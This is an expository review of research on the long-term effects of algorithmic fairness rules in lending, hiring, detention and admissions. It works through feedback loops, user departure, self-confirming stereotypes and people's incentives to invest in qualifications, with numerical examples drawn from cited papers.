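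They also ran the process on FICO data, using transition probabilities they chose and assuming a leg-up effect throughout. Parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, and for some probabilities equal opportunity widened the gap in repayment rates. This is close to the reverse of Liu and colleagues' simulation, in which parity did active harm and equal opportunity did not. The most likely reason is that under a pure leg-up effect even an unqualified borrower has better prospects after a loan than after a refusal, so lending too much cannot hurt borrowers' prospects. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan to a weak applicant lowers that applicant's expected score.

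A transition model can represent that harm by assuming that acceptance helps qualified people and hurts unqualified ones. Zhang and colleagues have no general result for this case, and warn that slight changes in the scores or probabilities can reverse the conclusion. This case is probably the most realistic of theirs for lending.

A population may also never settle into a stable state. One simulation of detention decisions used data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and many sets of transition probabilities. Where detention reduced later reoffending, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29% of the sets. More reoffending led to more detention, which reduced reoffending and so led to less detention in the next round.

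### A hundred rounds of lending

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google simulated Liu and colleagues' lending problem over many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes two results that could not appear in a single round.

The lender that followed equal opportunity sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender would, and lent it too much. Over the simulation, the group's average credit score fell further behind than it did under the profit-maximising lender. But the group also received significantly more loans, so whether the rule harmed it depends on whether harm is measured by credit scores or access to credit. Liu and colleagues' one-step FICO simulation had shown little difference between equal opportunity and no rule.

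Second, equal true positive rates in every round need not produce equal rates overall. Suppose the lender accepts 50% of good borrowers from each group in year one and 90% in year two. Group A has 80 good borrowers in the first year and 20 in the second, while B has 20 and then 80. Over both years the lender has accepted 58 of A's 100 good borrowers and 82 of B's. It complied with equal opportunity each year, but the overall rates differ because most of A's good borrowers applied in the year with the lower acceptance rate.

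### When badly served people leave

All of these models assume that everyone stays in the pool. When people leave because an algorithm serves them badly, they also stop supplying the data that could improve it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this for services such as speech recognition, which makes more errors on minority accents. In each round, the share of a group's users who stay is lower when the algorithm makes more errors on that group. New users arrive at a constant rate, and the company retrains its algorithm to minimise the average error across all current users.

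Hashimoto and colleagues use a simple case to show why equal participation can be unstable. The algorithm must give everyone the same number. One group wants −1 and the other wants +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the number they get and the number they want. If the groups are the same size, the best compromise is 0. Everyone then has a loss of 1 and, with the retention function *e*^(−loss), about 37% of each group stays.

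Suppose two groups each have 500 users, and each gains 316 newcomers per round to replace those who leave. If by chance one group has 505 users and the other 495, the average moves 0.01 towards the larger group, whose retention rises to 37.5% while the other's falls to 36.1%. The lead grows from 10 users to about 11 in the next round, and it keeps growing by roughly a tenth per round at first. Apart from the even split, the only resting points Hashimoto and colleagues find are those where the algorithm gives one group exactly what it wants.

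Whether equality between the groups survives a small disturbance depends on how much a better fit for one group worsens the fit for the other, and on how readily people leave when errors rise. If users in the example were half as sensitive to errors, the lead would shrink by about a quarter each round. In another example, two groups start with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds one group has almost no users left.

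Their remedy is to train the algorithm for the worst case rather than the average. The method, distributionally robust optimisation, gives extra weight to the people with the largest errors. It requires no group labels, only a lower limit on the smallest group's share of the population. In the example above, an algorithm that minimised the worse-off group's loss would stay at 0, and the lead of 10 users would drop below 4 in one round. They also tested the method on a text-autocomplete task with crowd workers, and minority users were more satisfied than with ordinary training.

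Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) add fairness rules to this kind of model in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. They prove that if a group always gets more favourable decisions when its share of the population is larger, then once its share starts to shrink, it will keep shrinking. Parity and equal opportunity can both allow this. Whether a rule does so depends on whether it equalises what makes people leave.

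In the example of the lender with twenty applicants, equal opportunity accepted 40% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose those rates persist, only accepted people come back, and 30 newcomers from each group arrive every round. Group A then settles at 50 applicants and group B at 100. Parity would have kept the groups equal in number. But if people left because of errors, as users of a speech recogniser might, the company would need to equalise error rates instead, and parity might not help.

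Departures can also distort the fairness figures. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated loan applicants who leave after two consecutive unjust refusals, or after one refusal if they see their own group doing worse among the people they know. Applicants whom the lender correctly rejects as likely defaulters also leave. After the first departures, the difference in retention between the groups was 26.6 percentage points with no fairness rule, 9.4 with parity and 4.2 with equal opportunity. The lender without a rule also looked fairer than it would have if everybody had stayed, because many of the people it had treated badly had left and were no longer counted.

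On their measure of long-run unfairness, however, the lender without a rule scored 0.24 after five rounds, against 0.33 for equal opportunity and 0.61 for parity. A rule designed to equalize approval chances at a future date scored 0.05. Some of the divergence between the groups comes from the set-up, because the simulation improves the advantaged group's features by 1.0 per round and the other group's by only 0.2, whatever the lender decides.

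### Gaps that begin by chance

Chance can separate two groups even if nobody leaves and the selection is fair. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models two groups of equal size competing over many generations for a limited number of college places. Every person is a high type or a low type. The college admits high types first, and people of the same type have the same chance of admission in either group. If there are 60 places, and 50 people in one group and 40 in the other are high types, the groups get about 33 and 27 places. This rule satisfies equalised odds in every round. Attending college makes a person more likely to be or remain a high type.

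Luck alone then opens gaps between the groups' shares of high types. If each person has an even chance of being a high type, the difference in shares has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between two groups of 100, and 0.7 points between two groups of 10,000. Pokharel and colleagues prove that such gaps close on average, though new ones keep appearing. Gaps last longer when college makes a bigger difference to people's prospects.

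The outcome changes if members of whichever group is ahead get even a slight extra chance of becoming high types, perhaps through better contacts. In a simplified calculation, suppose half of any gap carries over to the next generation and the leading group gains an extra 2 points each time. The gap then settles at 4 points. If 90% carries over, it settles at 20. The group that happens to get ahead first can stay ahead permanently, even though the groups began identical and the college never favoured either. A fairness rule that restores equality once would therefore not be enough to maintain it.

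### The price of fairness over one round and many

A longer horizon can also change how much fairness costs. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a rule that limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the decisions. It defines the price of fairness as the largest fraction of its profit that a lender could lose by following the rule, across all possible populations.

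In a single round that fraction can be close to 1, even for groups that are almost the same. Suppose 1% of B are strong applicants, the groups are otherwise identical, and a loan to anyone else would lose money and lower the borrower's score. All the profit comes from lending to that 1%, but those loans raise B's average and widen the gap. If the rule forbids any widening and the lender refuses to make harmful loans, it can't lend at all and loses all its profit, though the amount may be tiny.

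Jabbari and Wang prove that simple investment policies, which put raising scores first, keep the price low over many rounds. For example, two loans to a middling applicant from the previous section lost the bank 0.15 on average when repaying once raised the applicant's chance of repaying to 90%. If the bank stops lending to anyone who defaults, a third loan brings in an expected 0.315, which puts the bank ahead after three rounds. The bank would not be ahead if good borrowers took their improved scores to a competitor, but this cannot happen in Jabbari and Wang's model because it has only one lender.

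However, a policy that leads to a fair outcome in the long run can still leave large gaps between groups in the early rounds. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes policies that steer a population towards a fair equilibrium. In an example that starts from FICO data, the groups' chances of getting and repaying loans differed widely for the first 20 steps but ended up close together. People refused loans in those early steps may never benefit. Another option is to change what the rule equalises in each round. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes giving rejected people in each group the same chance of reaching the threshold with a limited amount of effort. In one simulated example, this narrowed the gap between the groups' score distributions, while three other rules, including equal opportunity, widened it.

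### Applicants who respond to the lender's policy

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models changes in both wealth and participation. Its simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting differences taken from real income data. Repaying a loan makes the borrower wealthier. People apply more often when their group is richer and when the lender has recently approved others in it. The lender improves its policy by trial and error, using a reinforcement learning method that accounts for applicants' responses to the policy.

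| What the lender maximises | Total profit | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 million | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 million | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 million | 47 |

Equal opportunity made little difference because the lender satisfied it early, and the penalty then stopped affecting its choices. Men started out wealthier, applied more and ended up with four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. The true positive rates stayed equal while the number of women they were based on shrank.

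The penalty on unequal wealth kept working because the gap kept tending to reopen, and it cost the lender about a third of its profit. Applying a rule to outcomes instead of decisions was not enough by itself. When Palit and colleagues had the lender raise the poorer group's wealth instead of penalising the gap, women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's, and the final gap was 3,082.

Their simulator leaves out the main danger in Liu and colleagues' model, which is that a loan can harm the borrower. In the simulator, a default costs the lender the loan but leaves the borrower no poorer, and nobody's chance of defaulting ever changes. So a lender can close the wealth gap by lending generously to women without any risk of harming them. The simulation study *FairSense* (2025) describes its method as a "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on how faithfully it models the environment,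 and the same is true of this simulator's results.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Outside a simulation, a lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead a lender that checks fairness using only those people. Because they were all accepted, the true positive rate among them is 100% in every group, so the lender always appears to satisfy equal opportunity.

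It could instead predict the missing outcomes. For a comparison of qualification rates, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

measured gap = true gap + (*r*_B × *e*_B − *r*_A × *e*_A),

where *r* is a group's rejection rate and *e* is the average amount by which the predictions overstate the qualification rate among its rejected members. Suppose the true rates are 40% in A and 80% in B, the lender rejects 70% of A and 30% of B, and the predictions are 20 points too high in both groups. The measured rates are then 54% and 86%, and the gap looks like 32 points instead of 40. The predictor was equally wrong about both groups, but the lender relied on it more often for A.

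The true gap can't exceed 10 points if the measured gap and this distortion each stay within 5 points. The lender can't observe the distortion directly, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it from everyone accepted under earlier policies, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now rejected. Their learning algorithm also encourages the lender to accept some people whose outcomes are uncertain. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm was nearly as fair as a lender that could see every outcome.

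### A guaranteed limit on delayed harm

Most of the methods so far require a model of how decisions change people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) instead uses records of what happened after earlier decisions. Its algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), lets the user set a minimum for a group's average later outcome, such as its savings rate two years after a loan decision. The user also sets a tolerated risk, say 10%, and ELF guarantees that the chance it returns a decision rule that misses the minimum is no higher than that.

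For each person, ELF needs a record of their features, their group, whether they turned out to be qualified, what the old rule decided, how likely it was to make that decision, and the later outcome. It uses one part of these records to find a promising new rule, then uses the rest to estimate what would have happened under that rule.

The estimate works by reweighting. Suppose the old rule approved each applicant in group A with a 50% chance, and two years later the approved applicants saved 6% of their income on average and the rejected ones 4%. The average under the old rule was 5%. A new rule would approve each of them with an 80% chance. Approved cases now get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and rejected cases a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the estimated savings rate is

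0.5 × 1.6 × 6% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4% = 5.6%.

ELF then allows for sampling error. If the user sets the minimum at the old average of 5%, ELF returns the new rule only when there is enough confidence that the true figure is above 5%. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, which it is always allowed to do.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, using a classifier that predicted who would find full-time work. They required later outcomes to be no worse than before for both Black and white youth. In 500 trials, every rule that ELF returned met both requirements, while the methods that enforced static fairness rules always failed at least one. With about 4,000 records, ELF found a solution 91% of the time. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, and the difference shrank as the data grew. The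 later outcomes were synthetic, generated by a formula in which the prediction had a strong effect, so the experiment tests the statistical method rather than any actual effect on foster youth.

ELF's data requirements are hard to meet in practice. The old rule must have involved some randomness. A lender with a strict threshold never approves anyone below it, so its records contain no evidence of how a loan would affect those people, and ELF can't evaluate a rule that would accept them. A lender would also lack repayment outcomes for the people it refused. Outcomes take years to appear, so the guarantee holds only if people still respond to decisions as they did when the lender collected the data.

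## How does an algorithm's accuracy change whether people invest in qualifications?

Zhang and colleagues assumed that people have fixed chances of becoming qualified after each decision. But someone considering a course can compare its cost with how much it would improve her prospects, and an algorithm's mistakes affect that comparison. If an employer's test often misses skilled applicants, or often passes unskilled ones, learning the skill makes less difference to whether she gets the job.

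### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists studied this incentive long before employers used algorithms. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) examines how employers' low opinion of a group can be correct even when the group starts out no different from any other. In the paper's model, workers first decide whether to pay for training, which is the only way to become qualified. An employer then sees each worker's group and a noisy signal of their ability, such as a test result, and decides whether to give them a well-paid job. Training costs and test reliability are the same in both groups.

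One of their examples uses a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. The numbers here are invented to fit it. Among qualified workers, 20% pass and 80% get an unclear result. Among unqualified workers, 60% fail and 40% get an unclear result. The employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker and loses 1 from hiring an unqualified one. The job is worth 0.7 to any worker. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if training is worth 0.42, the 42% of workers with costs below that will train.

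Everyone who passes is qualified and everyone who fails is not, so the employer only has to decide whether to hire workers with unclear results. Hiring them is worthwhile if at least half of them are qualified, which is true when at least a third of the whole group is qualified.

Suppose employers are lenient and hire workers with unclear results. A trained worker is then certain to get a job, and an untrained one has a 40% chance. Training therefore raises the chance of a job by 60 percentage points, which is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so 42% of the group trains. Because that is more than a third, employers gain by being lenient.

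If employers are strict and hire only those who pass, training raises a worker's chance of a job from zero to 20%. That gain is worth 0.14, so 14% of workers train. This is less than a third, so being strict is also profitable for employers.

Employers can therefore believe that 42% of one group and 14% of an identical group are qualified, act on both beliefs, and find both confirmed. The low belief is also stable, because even if employers came to think that 25% of the second group were qualified, they would still apply a strict standard, and 14% of that group would still train.

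Nobody gains from the low belief. Employers earn 18.8 per 100 workers when they are lenient and the group expects it, compared with 2.8 when they are strict and the group expects that. But in a large market, no single employer can fix this. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one lenient employer barely changes the value of training, and it loses money on the unclear applicants it hires. Coate and Loury leave open whether competition would eventually drive out employers with low beliefs.

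How easily a low belief confirms itself depends on the test:

| Test | Unclear results, qualified / unqualified | Qualification rate at which leniency pays | Share who train if employers are strict / lenient | Where the group can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 80% / 60% | 43% | 14% / 28% | 14% |
| Original | 80% / 40% | 33% | 14% / 42% | 14% or 42% |
| Sharper | 50% / 20% | 29% | 35% / 56% | 56% |

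With the sharper test, 35% of the group would train even if employers were strict. That is enough to make employers lenient, so their low opinion of the group can't last. With the noisier test, the good outcome can't last, because only 28% would train under lenient employers, who would then turn strict. A group that faces a noisier test than everyone else could therefore be stuck with only 14% training, even if employers started with a high opinion of it.

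### Why both kinds of error matter

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend this model to algorithms that use many features of an applicant, and to groups whose features differ. A person invests when

reward × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost.

These two rates are a person's chances of getting the reward with and without investing, so only the difference between them gives a reason to invest.

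With a reward of 0.5, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, investing is worth 0.4. If the algorithm rejects more qualified people and the true positive rate falls to 70%, investing is worth 0.3. Investing is also worth 0.3 if the true positive rate stays at 90% but the algorithm accepts more unqualified people, raising the false positive rate to 30%. Accepting more unqualified people can therefore discourage investment as much as rejecting more qualified people.

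Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to whether people will invest in qualifications. When 5% of a group is qualified, an algorithm that rejects everyone is 95% accurate but gives nobody a reason to invest.

Equal opportunity doesn't equalise incentives either, because it doesn't constrain the false positive rate. In the example of the lender with twenty applicants, becoming a good borrower under equal opportunity would raise a person's chance of a loan from 17% to 75% in group A, but only from 50% to 75% in group B. Equalised odds, which equalises both error rates, would give the two groups the same incentive if the reward is also the same.

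Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, find that equalised odds can be the best rule even for an institution with no interest in fairness. Their example is a court that wants to minimise crime. People decide whether to commit a crime, and the court then sees noisy evidence about each of them. If the evidence is equally reliable for every group, the court does best to demand the same strength of evidence from everyone. A court that cared only about correct verdicts would also use each group's crime rate, and would convict members of a high-crime group on weaker evidence. This would weaken the link between what people do and what happens to them, because nobody controls their group's crime rate. The strict employers in Coate and Loury's model also accept weaker incentives in exchange for more accurate decisions when they treat an unclear result differently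 depending on the worker's group.

The result depends on the evidence being equally reliable for both groups. If the evidence were perfect for one group and noisy for the other, the best rule would make no mistakes about the first group and some about the second.

### One rule for two different groups

In Liu, Wilson and colleagues' model, the institution has to use the same rule for everyone (equal treatment). It chooses the rule that earns it the most at the current qualification rates. A new batch of people then decides whether to invest under that rule, and the institution chooses again.

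If some rule classifies everyone in both groups correctly, investment is as high as the reward allows. The true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero, so with a reward of 0.5 and investment costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of each group invests. This is the only equilibrium in which anyone invests.

A nearly perfect rule does nearly as well as a perfect one. Suppose there is a single group, the institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one, and a rule exists that misjudges at most 2% of qualified people and at most 2% of unqualified people. If the qualification rate starts between 20% and 80%, it then ends at 45% or higher. The starting point matters because when very few people are qualified, even a low error rate can mean that many of those accepted are unqualified. At a qualification rate of 1%, the same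 rule could accept two unqualified people for every qualified one, and the institution might prefer to accept nobody.

Problems can arise when each group has a perfect rule but no single rule is perfect for both. Suppose an admissions test gives scores from 0 to 1. In group 1, qualified people score evenly between 0.5 and 1 and unqualified people evenly below 0.5. In group 2, the dividing line is 0.8, perhaps because its members get more coaching. The reward is 0.5 and costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The groups are the same size, and the college gains as much from a qualified student as it loses on an unqualified one.

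Between 0.5 and 0.8, every applicant from group 1 is qualified and every applicant from group 2 is not. A threshold *t* in this range therefore rejects some of group 1's qualified applicants and accepts some of group 2's unqualified ones. The shares who invest are

group 1: 0.5 × (1 − *t*)/0.5 = 1 − *t*,

group 2: 0.5 × [1 − (0.8 − *t*)/0.8] = 0.625*t*.

A lower threshold encourages group 1 and discourages group 2.

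The college then reconsiders. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 lets in another 2% of group 1's qualified applicants and another 1.25% of group 2's unqualified ones. Lowering therefore pays if

2 × (group 1's qualification rate) > 1.25 × (1 − group 2's qualification rate).

This comparison does not depend on where the threshold is, so the college lowers the threshold all the way to 0.5 or raises it all the way to 0.8.

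| Threshold | Qualification rate, group 1 / group 2 | Left side / right side of the comparison | What the college does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% / 31% | 1.00 / 0.86 | Keeps 0.5 |
| 0.615 | 38% / 38% | 0.77 / 0.77 | Is indifferent |
| 0.8 | 20% / 50% | 0.40 / 0.63 | Keeps 0.8 |

All three rows are equilibria, but the equal one is unstable. If the college set the threshold at 0.61, a slightly larger share of group 1 and a slightly smaller share of group 2 would invest. The college would then benefit from lowering the threshold, and would move to 0.5 in the next round. If it set the threshold at 0.62, it would move to 0.8 instead.

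Which group ends up ahead depends on the qualification rate at which both start. If both start at 45%, the college picks 0.5 and group 1 moves ahead. If both start at 35%, the college picks 0.8 and group 2 moves ahead. An observer who arrived later would see a college that treats everyone alike and a group that invests less, and might conclude that the group is less ambitious.

The two unequal outcomes are both stable only when the reward, *w*, is between about 0.45 and 0.61. The college keeps a threshold of 0.5 if 2*w* > 1.25(1 − 0.625*w*), which gives *w* > 0.449. It keeps a threshold of 0.8 if 0.8*w* < 1.25(1 − *w*), which gives *w* < 0.610. (The general formulas for these two limits appear to be swapped in the main text of the preprint.) Below this range only the threshold of 0.8 is stable, and above it only the threshold of 0.5 is.

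A bigger reward can therefore make a group invest less. At a reward of 0.60, with the threshold at 0.8, 24% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 invest. If the reward rises to 0.62, so many more people in both groups are qualified that the college lowers its threshold to 0.5. The share who invest then rises to 62% in group 1 and falls to 39% in group 2.

Groups can invest unequally even when no test favours one of them. Liu, Wilson and colleagues also consider a college that weighs several kinds of evidence, where the best weights differ by group. Letters of recommendation, for example, often stress different traits in women and men. The groups are otherwise symmetric. If the college gains more from accepting a qualified applicant than it loses from accepting an unqualified one, it uses the weights that suit whichever group has more qualified members, and the other group then invests less. With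 two kinds of evidence and best weightings 45 degrees apart, a reward of 0.5 leads 50% of the favoured group to invest and 25% of the other. A compromise weighting would lead 37.5% of each group to invest, but the college gains less from it and so has no reason to keep using it.

Higher training costs make this worse. Suppose a disadvantaged group's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2.5, so only 20% of its members would invest even under the weights that suit it best. In the other group, 25% invest even under the wrong weights, so the college always uses the weights that suit that group. The disadvantaged group's investment rate then settles at 10%, although its costs alone would have lowered it only to 20%.

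### Institutions that anticipate the response

The college and the employers discussed so far react to the qualification rates they find, without considering how their own rule produced them. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) compares such an employer with one that anticipates how workers will respond.

Suppose one employer sets the rule for the whole market in the pass, fail and unclear example. If it turns lenient towards the group at 14%, it loses 20.4 per 100 workers in the first round, because those workers have already decided whether to train. From the second round on, it earns 18.8 per round instead of 2.8, so its total earnings are higher by the end of the third. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on pay and profits, an anticipating employer always ends up with a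 more skilled workforce than a reacting one. If its test can also separate qualified from unqualified workers almost perfectly, it brings both groups to nearly the same qualification rate, while a large gap can persist under a reacting employer.

This conclusion depends on whether the employer can set a separate rule for each group. If it must use one threshold for both, an employer that looks ahead may choose the less equal outcome. Suppose the college in the admissions example has 100 applicants from each group. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts 50 qualified people from group 1 and 31 from group 2, along with about 26 unqualified people from group 2, for a net gain of about 55. At 0.8, it accepts 8 people from group 1 and 50 from group 2, all of them qualified, for a net gain of 58. A college that looked ahead would therefore choose 0.8, although fewer people invest overall and the gap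 between the groups is 30 percentage points instead of 19.

Somerstep and colleagues also simulated a more realistic market, in which skill comes in degrees. Workers were generally more skilled under an anticipating employer but worse off on average, presumably because they paid for the extra training. The anticipating employer no longer noticeably reduced the gap between groups in a version where competition sets wages, the groups have different training costs, and each group's skills affect the value of the other's. Because several assumptions changed at once, the simulation can't show which one removed the benefit.

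### Cycles

Sometimes the process never settles. This happens in the admissions example when the dividing lines move to 0.2 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, and the reward rises to 0.8.

1. At a threshold of 0.2, 80% of group 1 and 32% of group 2 invest. The college is accepting many unqualified people from group 2, so it raises the threshold to 0.5.
2. At 0.5, 50% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 invest. Few unqualified people are left in group 2, so the college lowers the threshold to 0.2 again.

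This is a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that the process never leaves. It occurs for any reward between about 0.72 and 0.98. The process cycles because each threshold produces applicants who make the other threshold more profitable, whereas in the earlier version each threshold produced the applicants who made it profitable. Liu, Wilson and colleagues find the same pattern in their model with several kinds of evidence when the institution loses more from a wrong acceptance than it gains from a correct one. The institution uses the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified members, that group invests more, and the institution then switches rules.

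The size of the swings depends on how fast people respond, and the example assumes that everybody responds at once. If only a tenth of the people were replaced each round, the college would still switch between its two thresholds, but both qualification rates would stay between about 58% and 64%. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) describes a labour market that adjusts slowly because new workers choose their training according to the current hiring rule while older workers retire. It treats the long-run workforce as the response to the rule.

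Slow turnover doesn't remove the inequality in the earlier version. At a threshold of 0.5, 50% of one group and 31% of the other would still invest in each new cohort, and the college would still have no reason to change the threshold.

### When no rule is accurate even within a group

Real scores rarely separate qualified people from unqualified people perfectly. Liu, Wilson and colleagues fitted curves to the FICO data and found that the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap substantially within each racial group. Because of this overlap, no rule is perfect even for a single group, and the group can have several equilibria, as in Coate and Loury's example.

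The institution rejects everyone when almost nobody is qualified and accepts everyone when almost everybody is. In both cases, people have no incentive to invest in qualifications because doing so wouldn't change their chances of being accepted.

This example uses the lender and three-level score from the leg-up example, where 50% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people score high, and 40% of each group score medium. The reward is 0.8, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

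| Qualification rate now | Whom the lender accepts | True minus false positive rate | Qualification rate next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 17% | Nobody | 0 | 0% |
| 17% to 50% | High scorers | 40 points | 32% |
| 50% to 83% | High and medium scorers | 40 points | 32% |
| Over 83% | Everybody | 0 | 0% |

The share of the group that invests settles at either 32% or zero. If it starts at 10%, it never recovers, because the lender accepts no one and so no one has a reason to invest. A group that starts at 90% also collapses, because the lender accepts everyone, which removes the reason to invest. With slow turnover, the share would fall only until the lender became selective again, and would then settle at 32%. Under a perfectly accurate rule, 80% would invest.

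Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that, with smoother scores and costs, a group has at least two equilibria above zero if any qualification rate leads to a higher one in the next round. An equilibrium is stable if a one-point change in the qualification rate produces a change of less than one point in the following round. The lowest equilibrium above zero is usually unstable and acts as a tipping point, so qualification rates rise in groups that start above it and fall in groups that start below it.

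They also simulated this with FICO scores for Asian and Hispanic borrowers. When each group had its own rule, a group's final qualification rate could depend on its initial rate. But they chose a distribution of training costs with two peaks to produce several equilibria, so the simulation is only weak evidence of how common this dependence is.

### How far the assumptions hold

These models assume that the institution knows its error rates for the whole population, but a real one would face the problem of selective labels. A strict employer in Coate and Loury's market never learns how many workers with unclear results could have done the job, because it doesn't hire them, so a mistaken belief can last. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) models firms that may be wrong about how skilled a group is and pay its members accordingly. It holds skills fixed,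 but a mistake can matter more when people respond to it. Suppose 42% of a group is qualified and employers wrongly come to believe that the figure is 25%. They become strict, and only 14% of the next cohort trains, so the employers' estimate is now too high. Better data at that point would only confirm that being strict is profitable.

Applicants also need to know the error rates. Liu, Wilson and colleagues assume that people judge their chances from what has happened to others in their group. That seems plausible when a large employer uses a stable rule, but much less so when the algorithm changes every few months or nobody outside the firm understands it.

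The models also assume that everybody gets the same fixed reward. Coate and Loury defend this on the grounds that paying groups differently for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, and they doubt that letting wages vary would change their conclusions about beliefs. But people can still expect different rewards. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) model a contest for a limited number of places. Selection depends only on merit, but one group expects to gain less from being selected. One reason they cite is pay gaps, such as American women earning 83.1% of what men earned in 2021. Another is that language models give different salary advice to equally qualified people from different demographic groups.

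In a simple version of the contest, two equally able groups of the same size get in at different rates because they value a place differently. People in group 1 value a place at anything from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and people in group 2 value it at 20% less. Everyone who wins has to make about the same effort, so only people who value a place at more than that effort compete. If there are places for half the population, 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 2 get in. If there are places for a fifth, the required effort rises, and the figures become 29% and 11%. The selection makes no errors, so a more accurate algorithm would not narrow the gap. Celis and colleagues note that disadvantaged people can also value a place more, for instance in education or credit, where they may have more to gain because they have fewer alternatives.

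The assumption that people can make themselves qualified is reasonable for many job skills but weaker for loans, because a good business owner may still default in a recession. Suppose investing makes a person qualified only 60% of the time. Even under a perfect rule, a reward of 0.5 is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to someone deciding whether to invest. Only 30% of the group invests, and 18% becomes qualified, compared with 50% if investing always worked. A group more exposed to bad luck will invest less for that reason alone, and an institution that sees only the 18% could easily mistake bad luck for a lack of effort.

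People may not weigh costs and benefits as precisely as the models require. In a laboratory test of a hiring quota, participants invested more than the theory predicted (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*).

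## Which interventions raise investment by a disadvantaged group?

People invest when the reward, multiplied by how much qualifying raises their chance of getting it, exceeds the cost of investing. A fairness rule usually changes people's chances of getting the reward, while a subsidy lowers the cost. Several rules that seem to favor a disadvantaged group barely increase the difference between a qualified and an unqualified member's chances, and some reduce it.

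### Equal hiring rates and lowered standards

Coate and Loury studied how a law requiring employers to hire from two groups at the same rate (demographic parity) affects employers' low opinion of one group. An employer can comply by lowering its standard for the group it thinks is less qualified. If the standard falls far enough, members of that group get the job whether or not they train, so fewer of them train. Coate and Loury call this "patronization", according to *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021).

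In the previous section's example, 20% of trained workers pass the test and 80% get an unclear result, while 40% of untrained workers get an unclear result and 60% fail. Suppose the job is now worth 1 to a worker instead of 0.7, and everything else stays the same. With no fairness rule, employers can be strict with group A, where 20% of workers then train, and lenient with group B, where 60% do. Out of every 100 workers in group B, they hire all 60 who trained and 16 of the 40 who didn't, a hiring rate of 76%.

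Now the law requires employers to hire from both groups at equal rates, and A is a tenth of the workforce. Employers earn too much from B to hire fewer of its members, so they hire 76% of A as well. Only 52% of A pass the test or get an unclear result, so employers also hire half of the 48% who fail. A trained member of A is now certain to get a job, while an untrained one has a 70% chance. Training therefore raises the chance of a job by 30 percentage points, and 30% of the next cohort trains. As more people train, employers need fewer of those who fail, and the share who train settles at 40%, with employers still hiring a third of the members of A who fail.

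Group A has gained jobs and training but hasn't caught up with group B. An employer who checked its records would find that 79% of its hires from B were qualified, but only 53% of its hires from A. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (2020) summarises Coate and Loury as finding that the policy can eliminate a negative stereotype or appear to confirm it, depending on the parameters.

One parameter that matters is the value of the job:

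| Value of the job | Share who train with no rule, A / B | Share who train under equal hiring rates, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14% / 42% | 42% / 42% |
| 1.0 | 20% / 60% | 40% / 60% |
| 1.4 | 28% / 84% | 16% / 84% |

The policy works in the first row, where employers hire 65% of B, which is low enough for A to catch up. In the last row, they hire 90% of B and have to hire nearly everyone in A too. Training then raises an A member's chance of getting a job by only 11 percentage points, and members of A train less than they did when employers were strict with them.

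The outcome also depends on A's share of the workforce. If the job is worth 1 and A makes up between a third and 60% of the workforce, hiring people who failed the test would cost employers too much, so they hire everyone in A with an unclear result and reject some of B's unclear applicants until the hiring rates match. Training in B dips to 45% for one cohort, and after a few smaller swings training settles at 60% in both groups. If A makes up more than 60%, employers lose the least money by being strict with everybody, and training ends up at 20% in both groups.

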